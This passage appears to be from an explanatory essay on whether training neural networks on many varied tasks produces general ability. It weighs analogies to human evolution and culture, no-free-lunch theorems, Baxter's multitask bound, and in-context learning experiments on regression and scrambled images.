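The last row changes what human versatility implies about machines. If training is like evolution, people in submarines are an example of a trained system generalising far beyond its training, and a network trained on enough tasks might do the same. If training is more like learning within a lifetime, they show only that one learning method can master many subjects with practice in each. AlphaZero's method already did that for three games, with a separate network for each.

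The AI researcher Quintin Pope defends the lifetime mapping in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He describes humans in the ancestral and modern environments as different "training runs" of the same kind of learner, rather than one trained system moved from one environment to the other. Astronauts, for example, grew up with schools and books and practised in flight simulators, none of which ancient foragers had.

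Training a neural network doesn't fully match either human evolution or learning within a lifetime. It differs from evolution because the weights of a trained language model contain many facts about subjects such as chemistry and law, and a genome contains none. It differs from learning within a lifetime because a network usually starts with random weights, whereas a newborn has instincts and a brain already organised for learning. Anyone arguing from evolution therefore has to specify which of the two they are comparing to training.

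### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020 Ngo asked how many environments would lead training to general intelligence. Under his easy paths hypothesis, in many environments generally intelligent systems would do far better than narrow ones and training could produce such systems by steady improvement. Under his hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among elaborate ones that combine many separate tasks. If so, developers would need to find particular features that steer training away from narrow skills, such as competition between agents or realistic simulation.

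General intelligence can be hard to reach through training even when it would eventually lower the loss. Training moves in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. Suppose a chess network has a loss of 0.20. A general reasoner that could work out chess from its rules would have a loss of 0.05, but a half-built one would have a loss of 0.25. The first steps towards the reasoner would then raise the loss, while storing one more pattern of pieces would lower it to 0.19. The network therefore keeps storing patterns and becomes a narrow chess player.

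Ngo's first reason for taking hard paths seriously was the history of AI. Researchers had expected chess, Go and the video game StarCraft to require much more general intelligence than they did, and narrow systems mastered all three. His second reason was that a training loss rewards a system only for its performance on the training tasks. Developers can widen the range of tasks, but they can't come close to covering everything they would want a general system to do.

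He also listed features of human life that may have pushed our ancestors towards general intelligence, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching and dexterous fingers. If all of these were needed together, training in an environment that lacks a few of them may make no progress. Some would be hard to supply, since even the best video games of the time were far from letting a character pick up any object and use it as a tool.

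To test the intuition, Ngo imagined giving an animal species as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or using more energy, and letting its brain evolve for a hundred million years while its body stayed the same. If easy paths to intelligence are common, many species should eventually do advanced mathematics. He expected that most would not, because they live alone, gain little from language or can't handle complex tools. Elephants are a difficult case for either side, since they are long-lived and social, have huge brains and can manipulate objects. Ngo claimed that elephants would not reach human-level intelligence. This is a stronger claim than that they have not, since the first species to reach it would always find that the others had not.

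Nobody can run this experiment, and intuitions about it differ. The historical evidence is firmer, but most of it comes from systems trained on a single game, so we can infer less from it about training on thousands of different tasks.

In a written exchange in 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether developers would struggle to build rich enough environments. Yudkowsky thought they wouldn't, because posing a hard problem generally takes less effort than solving it. That is a good reason to expect a supply of difficult tasks, but the hard paths hypothesis is about whether such tasks lead to general solutions. Chess is difficult, for example, yet narrow programs mastered it.

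### Only intelligent species ask the question

General intelligence evolved on the African savannah, an environment that nobody designed to produce it. Ngo objected to treating this as good evidence for easy paths to general intelligence, because of an observer selection effect, a bias that arises when some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Only a species with general intelligence can study how it arose, so any species that does will find that its own environment was sufficient, however unlikely that was.

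Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two extreme possibilities. In the first, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the second, only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. In either case, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced human-level intelligence on its own planet.

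Philosophers disagree about what we should infer from our own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers of some relevant kind. All evolved observers come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that is common or rare, so our existence does not favour either possibility. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy rather than hard to evolve by 10<sup>1000</sup>, which would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no data.

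Those who accept only self-sampling can still learn from abilities that evolved outside the human line, because observers aren't guaranteed to find such abilities. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses have memory and use tools, as do crows and elephants, which also split from our line long ago. So evolving a crow's abilities from a primitive nervous system probably didn't take extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't show how much luck it took to get from abilities like a crow's to a person's. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that doesn't scale up, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks.

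The timing of human evolution also suggests that it required few "hard steps", meaning steps that would each normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. On the planets where all the hard steps happen to succeed, the chance that they are finished by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power of the number of steps. Humans appeared after about 4.4 billion of the Earth's roughly 5.5 billion habitable years, or 80 per cent of the total. With seven hard steps, 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21 per cent, of the successful planets would have finished this early. With a hundred, only about one in five billion would have. The same model implies that at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

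The selection effect therefore weakens the argument from evolution but does not refute it. A single lucky step can still be very unlikely, and even if intelligence evolved without much luck, imitating evolution could take a lot of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10<sup>16</sup>, and a century of progress at the usual rate would not have closed the gap. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>.

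### GPT-3 and the head start from culture

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict text, changed two people's views. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who wrote an AI alignment newsletter, had considered hard paths a central reason to expect AGI later than others in his field. GPT-3 showed "quite a lot of generality", so he thought it more likely that designing the environment wouldn't be too difficult, and he moved his AGI forecasts earlier. Ngo agreed that the environment seemed to matter less than he had thought.

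Ngo did not abandon the hard paths hypothesis. Deep Blue had played superb chess without being able to reason about anything else, and he saw a much weaker version of the same lesson in GPT-3, which handled language well but arguably could not reason. Later language models do reason, but their developers added reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from them whether predicting text would have been enough.

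GPT-3 is also an odd test of the hypothesis, because its training text was written by a species that was already generally intelligent. Its success suggests that learning from the products of human thought is an easier path to general intelligence. It does not show how a system would fare in an environment without those products, which is where human intelligence began.

By the 2021 exchange, Ngo had made this difference part of his explanation of human evolution. He thought the basic workings of the brain had probably not changed much since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, because the two species' brains are so similar and the time was short. He attributed humans' greater achievements to larger brains, small adaptations that make children attend to language and imitate others, and a rich culture to learn from. Chimpanzees evolved without an accumulating culture, so selection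 never directed their intelligence towards technology. Machines train on human culture from the beginning. If Ngo is right, they have already received the boost that culture gave our ancestors, and we shouldn't expect a second one from the same source.

Yudkowsky agreed that memorising more and more patterns eventually requires understanding them at an abstract level. But he doubted that this process could get systems built like GPT-3 to generalise as deeply as people do from as few examples. Ngo conceded that his own view deserved somewhat less credit because he had adopted it only after seeing the GPT models succeed.

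Pope goes further and attributes the breadth of human ability mainly to culture, which he describes as an expanding supply of training data. His rough calculation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* assumes that a brain makes two changes a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. The calculation treats a change in one brain as equal to a generation of selection, and the ten-thousandth is a guess. But it is hard to dispute that culture advances much faster than the genome, since people went from the first powered aeroplane to the Moon in 66 years with essentially the same genes.

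Yudkowsky remarks that humans are better suited to running and throwing than to programming. Pope answers similarly that evolution supplied a learning process with some biases, and that powerful thinking comes mostly from applying simple learning processes to complex data. He points out that engineers developed the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, for language, but it also learns to recognise images, process audio and play games with almost no modification. Brains are flexible too, as the regions that served a lost sense take on other work.

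If this is right, a machine's breadth should depend mainly on the breadth of its data, and evolution gives no reason to expect sudden new abilities in fields the data don't cover. But culture can't be the whole explanation even for humans, because chimpanzees also learn from one another and each addition to human culture went beyond its inventor's "training data".

### Will people or training design the learner?

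Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to the evolution analogy on different grounds in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. The analogy requires that an automatic search does most of the design work, that the programmers don't understand what it finds, and that the result can then build new knowledge without the search. Byrnes expects at least one of these conditions to fail. In his preferred analogy, the training code corresponds to the genome, and engineers take the place of evolution.

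One of his reasons is that engineers usually imitate nature by borrowing ideas from it, as the Wright brothers did from soaring birds, rather than by breeding generations of random machines and keeping the best. Another is that automatic design suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand. A program that recognises trucks fits this description, because a search can test it millions of times and trucks vary too much for someone to write the program by hand. Learning algorithms don't fit it, because they can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rest on a few simple principles, such as "if you've seen something, it's likely that you'll see it again".

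Byrnes wrote that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that any exceptions had not produced leading results. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) had already described one exception, a rule for learning from experience that was found by automatic search. The search used only a few toy environments, but the rule also worked on several complex Atari games. This is a modest example of an outer loop producing a learner that can cope with environments unlike those used to produce it.

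The later history gives some support to both sides. Researchers still search for such rules, but the search takes a lot of computation. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), a successor called DiscoRL needed about 34.2 billion steps of play across 57 Atari games to reach its best rule. *GREMLIN* itself used about 225 million steps in computer-generated games, with smaller agents and simpler inputs. People still design much of the surrounding system, including the standard method that turns a rule's output into weight changes.

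In-context learning is a more serious problem for Byrnes's argument, because it is a case of ordinary training producing a system that can itself learn. He accepts that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI. A person who notices that two beliefs conflict can work out a better view and keep building on it. GPT-3's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so it loses whatever it works out once that text is no longer in its input. If Byrnes is right, a machine will get its knowledge from varied environments, but its ability to keep learning will come mainly from code that people write. Varied training could supply both if in-context learning can be made strong enough.

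### Preparing for what nobody foresaw

Byrnes and Pope think that the comparison with evolution makes machine training look less capable than it is or leads to the wrong predictions. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) think that machine learning researchers can still learn from evolution. They focus on Knightian uncertainty, which concerns events that nobody can list in advance, let alone assign probabilities to. Before the wheel existed, for example, nobody could have estimated the chance of its invention.

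In the mathematics of standard reinforcement learning, an agent maximises expected reward in an environment whose rules stay the same after training, so such events never occur. Developers can add variety by training one system on many problems, some collected and others imagined. Lehman and colleagues call this strategy "anticipate-and-train" and evolution's strategy "diversify-and-filter". Evolution continually produces different ways of living, and those that can't cope with later surprises die out. Many of the surprises come from other species, since every new adaptation in one species changes the conditions for its neighbours.

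Their main example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s, then spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. They contrast this with self-driving cars. A person who learned to drive in the United States can usually drive in Britain, if uncomfortably. In early 2025, they considered it exceedingly ambitious to expect the same of a self-driving system trained only on American roads.

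The mussel is weaker evidence than it looks. People notice the species that spread and rarely hear about the many that arrived and died, so the example is itself subject to a selection effect. The mussel also came from fresh water, so the Great Lakes were not entirely unfamiliar. Diversify-and-filter protects life as a whole by letting most lineages go extinct, which doesn't help a developer who needs one particular car to work. Lehman and colleagues' mathematical argument is stronger. If the training objective covers only anticipated situations, any competence in unanticipated ones has to be a by-product, and they argue that optimising heavily for the anticipated ones can even make a system more fragile elsewhere.

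### Evolution in simulation

Researchers can test some of these ideas by running artificial evolution many times under different conditions. This also avoids the observer selection effect, because they can count the runs that failed.

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, evolved simulated creatures with a spherical head and up to ten limbs. Each run started with 576 random bodies. Every creature learned to control its body through 5 million steps of reinforcement learning, then competed in a group of four, and the winner produced a mutated child. The child inherited the body plan but none of the learned control, so the experiment had an outer loop of evolution and an inner loop of learning, as in nature. A run covered about 4,000 bodies and an average of ten generations.

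Some populations evolved on flat ground and others on variable terrain, which Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* (2021) describes as a mixture of ridges, steps and hills. A third group also had to push a box to a target across that terrain. The researchers then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, such as patrolling, climbing a slope and handling a ball. The box-pushers' bodies beat the flat-ground bodies on seven. When the researchers cut the training to a fifth, bodies from both harder environments had a larger advantage over the flat-ground bodies, and they had it on all the tasks.

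The creatures also became faster learners. Within ten generations, the average time they needed to reach a set level of performance halved, although selection depended only on their performance at the end of learning. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to bodies that were easier to control because they were more stable and used less energy.

This is good evidence that an outer loop can produce better learners without selecting directly for learning speed, and that a more demanding environment helps. But only the bodies evolved, and all the creatures had the same learning algorithm. A stable body helps with almost any task that involves moving around, but not with abstract tasks like algebra. The creatures also had to train on each new task, so the result shows how quickly they learned, not what they could do without practice.

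*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents evolved inherited brains, with no reward and no learning during their lives. Agents reproduced if they found enough food and water, and populations exceeded 60,000. Some behaviours appeared only in sufficiently large worlds. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes agents that evolved to make long trips between the sea and the land for separate resources. This behaviour evolved reliably when the agents' senses were good enough. In small worlds, useful behaviours sometimes emerged and then disappeared through bad luck. These results fit Ngo's suspicion that the details of an environment matter, although long-distance foraging falls far short of general intelligence.

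The clearest experiment on variety is an older, simpler one. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved small logic circuits with four inputs, x, y, w and z, each either 0 or 1. One goal was to output 1 if x differs from y or w differs from z. Some populations had the same goal throughout, while for others it changed every 20 generations, for example to "x equals y, or w differs from z". All the goals had the same structure: a rule combining one test on x and y with another on w and z. They ran a similar experiment in which RNA molecules evolved to fold into shapes made of several separate parts.

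After a few thousand generations, populations that evolved under changing goals could often adapt to a familiar goal within one generation, usually through only one or two mutations. To test them on goals they had never encountered, the researchers mixed them in equal numbers with populations that had evolved under a fixed goal and recorded whose descendants took over. If evolving under changing goals made no difference, each side should win half the time.

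| New goal | What evolved | Runs won by the changing-goal side |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar parts in a new combination | RNA molecules | about 68% |
| Familiar parts in a new combination | Logic circuits | about 75% |
| One unfamiliar part | Logic circuits | about 70% |
| A goal chosen at random | Logic circuits | about 50% |

Evolving under varied goals helped populations adapt to a new goal only when it had the same structure as the earlier ones. If the new goal had even one unfamiliar part, RNA molecules that had evolved under varied goals adapted no faster than those that had evolved under a fixed goal. When the goals changed at random, with no shared structure, the populations typically failed to find any design that could adapt quickly to all of them.

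*How evolution learns to generalise* explicitly compares evolution to machine learning, treating a lineage's capacity to adapt to new environments as generalisation from past ones. On that reading, Parter and colleagues' results suggest that the number of environments matters less than what they have in common with each other and with the new task. We can't learn from human evolution how much chess, law and diving have in common for a machine trained on them.

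The adaptable circuits usually needed more components than circuits that had evolved for a single goal, and they kept the extra ones only while the goals kept changing. Once the researchers fixed the goal and added even a slight penalty for size, the ability to adapt declined sharply within a few tens of generations.

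## Why would training on many tasks give ability at new ones?

Parter and colleagues' circuits adapted quickly to new goals with the same structure as the old ones, but evolving under varied goals did not help them adapt to a goal chosen at random. A theorem in machine learning similarly limits what any amount of varied training can achieve.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning algorithms, there are loosely "as many" problems on which the first outperforms the second as the reverse. He scored the algorithms only on cases outside the training data, because a table that stored the training cases would get every one of them right.

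Suppose a learner sees the first three digits of a four-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the last. If all sixteen possible strings are equally likely, the last digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, because each beginning has one string that ends in 0 and one that ends in 1. Most people would predict 1 after 1, 1, 1, but predicting that a pattern will continue is right half the time, the same as predicting that it will break or tossing a coin. A longer string wouldn't help, because even after a million digits, 0 and 1 would be equally likely to come next.

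The theorem also applies to methods of choosing between algorithms. Developers often use cross-validation, which means holding back part of the training data and keeping whichever algorithm does best on that part. Keeping the worst one would work equally well on average across all possible problems.

The equality holds for losses that count answers as right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) noted that it fails for some others, such as squared error. In the digit example, always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, while answering 0 or 1 gives 0.5 on average. But answering 0.5 does better only because it hedges, and the learner still learns nothing from the earlier digits.

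The no free lunch theorem averages evenly over every possible problem, and almost all of those are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, which Legg and Hutter's measure also uses. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in about 500,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than the string. Real datasets usually compress by much more than 20 bits because they contain regularities.

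Networks also seem to favour regularities, even in kinds of data they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on topics such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and trained image-recognition networks on these images. The networks predicted the labels well, although the images had no spatial structure. In another test, GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the formulas that generated them became more complex. Language models with random weights also gave higher probabilities to simple sequences, so this bias comes partly from the network's design rather than its training data.

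Wolpert had already objected to arguments of this kind in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Showing that real problems are unevenly distributed does not justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm's biases also have to match the problems it encounters. A bias toward short programs is one more assumption about what those problems are like.

Wolpert is right that mathematics doesn't guarantee such a match, but the experiments are evidence that a partial one exists. The match is only partial because a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this limit prevents it from carrying out many short, simple algorithms, and that on some problems it learns shortcuts that generalise poorly.

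A related theorem applies to optimisation, the search for the best of many options. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally on a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the values of the options always produces another problem in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, in a search for the highest point in a range of hills, shuffling the heights produces a field of random spikes instead of another range of hills.

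No-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that is good at every conceivable problem, but not one that is good at chess, law and diving. They also mean that anyone who expects training on some tasks to help with others needs a reason to think the tasks have something in common.

### Shared subproblems

Someone who has only driven blue cars can drive a red one, because both tasks consist of the same smaller problems, such as staying in lane, judging distances and braking in time. An engineer who wanted a self-driving system to handle only blue cars would probably have to add something to stop it from driving red ones.

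Most pairs of tasks are not very similar, but what they do share can be hard to see. A ship's captain and a blacksmith both have to control movements in real time and correct errors as they go, even though their work looks unrelated. People may underestimate how much different tasks have in common because ships and anvils are easier to notice than error correction.

Go, one of Ngo's examples, shows that this idea has limits. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players without knowing anything about the world beyond the board.

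Even when tasks share a subproblem, a learner can succeed at them without solving that subproblem in a general way. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare two people who have just moved to a town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never visited and plan around rush-hour traffic. Beth's map is a simple world model, meaning information she can use to predict where each turn will take her.

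If there are only three destinations, Alice has less to learn than Beth. But 20 places have 190 routes between them, and 200 places have 19,900. The map grows much more slowly, because each street on it is part of many routes.

When a network with a limited number of weights has few tasks to learn, storing a separate answer for each may use the fewest weights. As tasks are added, a single method for the subproblem they share eventually uses fewer weights than all the separate answers. That method also works on tasks outside the training set, even though the training loss doesn't measure performance on them.

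This argument depends on three conditions. The tasks must share a subproblem, storing all the answers must take up a lot of the network's capacity, and training must be able to reach the general method in small steps. Ngo's hard paths hypothesis is mostly a doubt about the third condition.

### Storing lines and fitting lines

A small example shows the exact difference between the two kinds of learner. Suppose every task is to work out the slope of a straight line through the origin from some noisy points on it, where the noise has a variance of 0.25. The only two training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3. The new task has a slope of 2.5, and to keep the arithmetic simple, every example is the point x = 1, y = 2.5.

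One learner has stored the two training slopes. It assumes that one of them is correct and averages them according to how well each fits:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $w_i$ is a stored slope, $E_i$ is its total squared error on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. After one example, slope 1 has an error of 2.25 and a weight of 0.011, while slope 3 has an error of 0.25 and a weight of 0.607. The weighted average of the two slopes is 2.96.

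The other learner uses ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line that pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few data. It assumes only that slopes vary around zero with a variance of 1:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + \sigma^2}$$

After one example this gives 2.5 / 1.25 = 2.00. The table also shows the results when the true slope is 3, which is one of the training tasks, and every example is x = 1, y = 3.

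| Examples seen | New task (slope 2.5): stored slopes | New task: ridge regression | Training task (slope 3): stored slopes | Training task: ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.96 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.44 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.49 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

After one example of the new task, the learner with stored slopes gives a slightly closer answer than ridge regression. But further examples only increase the probability it assigns to a slope of 3, while ridge regression keeps getting closer to 2.5.

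On the training tasks, the learner that stores the slopes does better throughout. The training loss covers only those tasks, so a perfect training process would produce that learner. This is a problem for the hope that varied training produces general ability.

Adding tasks narrows the difference between the two. Twenty stored slopes spread between −3 and 3 would leave only small gaps. But if each task had eight separate slopes, with ten possible values for each, there would be 100 million combinations, too many for any realistic training set to include.

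### When a network changes from one to the other

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which kind of learner a transformer becomes. Each task had eight slopes. An input was a list of eight numbers, and the correct output was the sum of each number times its slope, plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks at random and trained the network on sequences of up to 16 examples, with each sequence drawn from a single task. They then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution with its weights fixed, so it could learn only from the examples in its context.

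With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the learner that stores slopes. It did almost perfectly on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

The change happened somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. The researchers found this by keeping the set of tasks the same and training on more sequences from each. With 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the network more like the learner that stores slopes, while with 32,768 it made the network more like ridge regression, including on tasks it had never encountered.

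Above the threshold, the network did slightly worse on its training tasks than it could have done by storing them. Its general ability depended on training not fully minimising the loss. Raventós and colleagues found that the network also beat a version of the storing learner that blurred its stored tasks by the best possible amount, so that each one covered some of its neighbours. This suggests that the network had not simply stored the tasks imprecisely. The threshold also stayed the same when they trained a smaller network for four times as long.

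The threshold rose only moderately as tasks became more complicated, from roughly 16,000 tasks with eight slopes to 33,000 with sixteen and 66,000 with thirty-two. The number of clearly different tasks grows exponentially with the number of slopes, so the network can't have succeeded by training on every kind of task.

The number of tasks needed for a network to switch to a general method also depended on its size. For a smaller network, with four layers instead of eight, this threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this network deeper or wider raised the threshold, although widening the larger one had no effect. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Most of this fits the storage argument, because a network with more room can store more tasks before a general method becomes more efficient.

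In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) had found a similar change with images. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by mixing up the pixels and reassigning the labels. In one task, a scrambled 3 might have the label 7. A transformer saw a series of labeled images and had to label the next one.

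The result depended on the number of training tasks:

- With few tasks, the transformer memorised them. It labelled images from those tasks correctly from the start, and further examples made no difference.
- With more tasks, it used the examples to recognise which training task it was facing. It improved during the series, but only on tasks from training.
- With at least 8,192 tasks, and a large enough network, it also improved on tasks it had never encountered.

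An ordinary network that saw one image at a time never reached the last stage. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, as one would expect if it was storing them.

Kirsch and colleagues also tested the transformer, which had trained only on scrambled digits, on other image collections. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on the hundredth image after 99 labelled examples. Guessing would score about 10 per cent. The second column gives the accuracy of a network that started from scratch and adjusted its weights after each example.

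| Images | Transformer trained on scrambled digits | Network learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 74% | 70% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62% | 51% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53% | 38% |
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR10) | 19% | 15% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15% | 10% |

The transformer learned faster than the standard method on every collection, so it had acquired a general learning procedure rather than knowledge of digits. It remained poor at photographs, but the procedure was much more useful when combined with knowledge of the subject. Accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45 per cent when the researchers first passed the images through a network trained on a large set of photographs.

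The two studies seem to disagree about size. Larger networks generalised more readily in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, but could need more tasks in Raventós and colleagues'. Both findings may be right, because a network needs enough capacity to carry out the general method, but extra capacity makes storing answers easier. Kirsch and colleagues also found that the number of weights mattered less than working memory, the amount of information about earlier examples that a network can use in its next prediction.

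Training could also fail to find the general method. In one run, the loss hardly changed for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Adding tasks made this flat stretch longer, so networks trained on too many tasks were still stuck when training ended. The researchers removed the flat stretch by giving one fixed arrangement of the labels a larger share of the training data, which let the network memorise something easy first. In this small example, changing the mixture of tasks made the general method easier to learn.

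### A general method can come first and then disappear

Storage space is one explanation for why networks learn general methods. Another, from Cagnetta and Christensen's *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), is that a general method can take less data to learn.

They studied artificial documents. Each document has a topic, which is a fixed set of probabilities for the words in a small vocabulary, and the network has to predict the next word. A specialised network knows the training topics and works out which one it is reading. A general network just counts. After $t$ words from a vocabulary of $K$, it gives a word that has appeared $c$ times a probability of

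$$\frac{c+1}{t+K}$$

With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that has appeared four times in the first ten has a probability of 5/42, or about 12 per cent. This rule works equally well for topics that were not in training.

To specialise, a network has to estimate the probability of every word in every topic. For $D$ topics and $N$ training documents of $T$ words each, the average loss above the specialised ideal is about

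$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

To specialise in 512 topics with 32 words, a network must estimate about 16,000 probabilities, which takes far more than 16,000 training words. The general counting rule involves only about $K^2$ numbers, or 1,024, however many topics there are. With enough topics, a network therefore has enough data to learn the counting rule well before it has enough to specialise.

The researchers trained a small transformer on such documents. As the amount of data grew, its loss on new topics first fell towards the best possible level, then rose again as the network specialised. With more topics, the network follows the general rule for longer, but in this theory it always stops eventually if the set of topics stays the same, the network is powerful enough and training continues.

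This is hard to reconcile with Raventós and colleagues' result that, above the threshold, more training made the network more general. They trained on 128 million sequences. With 32,768 tasks, that works out at about 7,800 examples for every slope the network would have had to store. If the estimate for topics applies here even roughly, a shortage of data can't explain why the network didn't specialise. More likely, the network lacked the capacity, or training got it no closer to the specialised solution. Either way, a network that is general at one point in training may not stay general if its developers add data without adding tasks.

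### How many tasks are enough?

These thresholds apply to particular networks and tasks. Jonathan Baxter proved a more general result in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). He assumed that all tasks, old and new, are random draws from one family, such as recognising individual faces. The first part of his network turns an input into $k$ features that all the tasks share, which for faces might include the distance between the eyes. Each task then has its own small output layer.

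Baxter asked how much training is enough to be confident that features which work on the training tasks will also work on new ones. His answer has two conditions:

$$n \gtrsim \frac{W\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

$$m \gtrsim \frac{(k + 1 + W/n)\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)/n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

- $n$ is the number of training tasks, and $m$ is the number of examples of each.
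- $W$ is the number of weights in the shared part of the network.
- $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable gap between the error on the training examples and the average error on new tasks.
- $\delta$ is the acceptable risk that the gap turns out larger.
- $\gtrsim$ means "is at least, up to a constant factor".

For a fixed level of accuracy, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to $k + W/n$, where $k$ is the number of features, $W$ is the number of shared weights and $n$ is the number of tasks. The second term shrinks as tasks are added because examples from every task help the network learn the shared features. The first term stays the same because each task still needs enough examples to learn its own output layer. With 10 features and 10,000 shared weights, the relative number of examples per task is 10,010 for one task, 110 for a hundred and 11 for ten thousand.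 Once the network has good features, a new task needs only about 10 on the same scale.

If developers care only about the training tasks, the condition on $m$ is enough, so a hundred tasks could already divide up most of the work of learning the shared network. Doing well on new tasks also requires meeting the condition on $n$, and the required $n$ grows with the size of the shared network. In the terms used earlier, broad skill may therefore take far fewer tasks than general capability.

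With 10,000 shared weights and a gap of 0.1, meeting the condition on $n$ takes about 2.3 million tasks, even if the constant factor is only 1. That many are sufficient in the worst case, and networks often need far fewer. Baxter mentions an experiment in which a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others.

The result also has limits that more data can't remove. It only bounds how much worse a model does on new tasks than on old ones, so it doesn't guarantee success on new tasks if no set of features works well on the training tasks. The bound applies to the average error, so a few new tasks can still go very badly. If the average error is 0.05, up to a tenth of new tasks could have an error of 0.5. Most importantly, the new tasks must come from the same family as the old ones, so training on thousands of faces guarantees nothing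 about contract law.

### Tasks outside the training family

The new tasks in Raventós and colleagues' experiments also came from the same distribution as the old ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) removed that condition. Each task had ten slopes, scaled so that the task corresponded to a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained transformers only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole, then tested them on tasks from the rest of the sphere. An angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers all of it.

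Networks trained on angles below about 120° did well inside their training region and worse outside it. Those trained on larger angles did about equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 raised the threshold to about 135°.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because most of a sphere's surface in ten dimensions is near the equator. The region within 120° contains about 94 per cent of all possible tasks, and the region within 135° contains more than 99 per cent. It is more impressive that networks trained within 45°, on less than 1 per cent of the sphere, did somewhat better near the opposite pole than any learner that assumes every task comes from the training region. As in the earlier experiments, this happened because the networks did not fit the training distribution perfectly.

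Specialising also had an advantage. A network trained on a small region beat the standard general method on new tasks from that region when it had only a few examples, because its training had already ruled out most slopes.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks to compare the effects of the number of tasks and their spread. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many similar tasks could handle new tasks of the same kind but not distant ones. Only networks trained on many varied tasks generalised to the whole sphere. Adding thousands of near-copies of existing tasks may therefore not help a model handle distant ones.

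But every task on the sphere was a linear rule, so the networks only had to extend one method to new slopes. The researchers found similar transitions in some nonlinear problems, but those also require far less transfer than using practice at chess to learn law.

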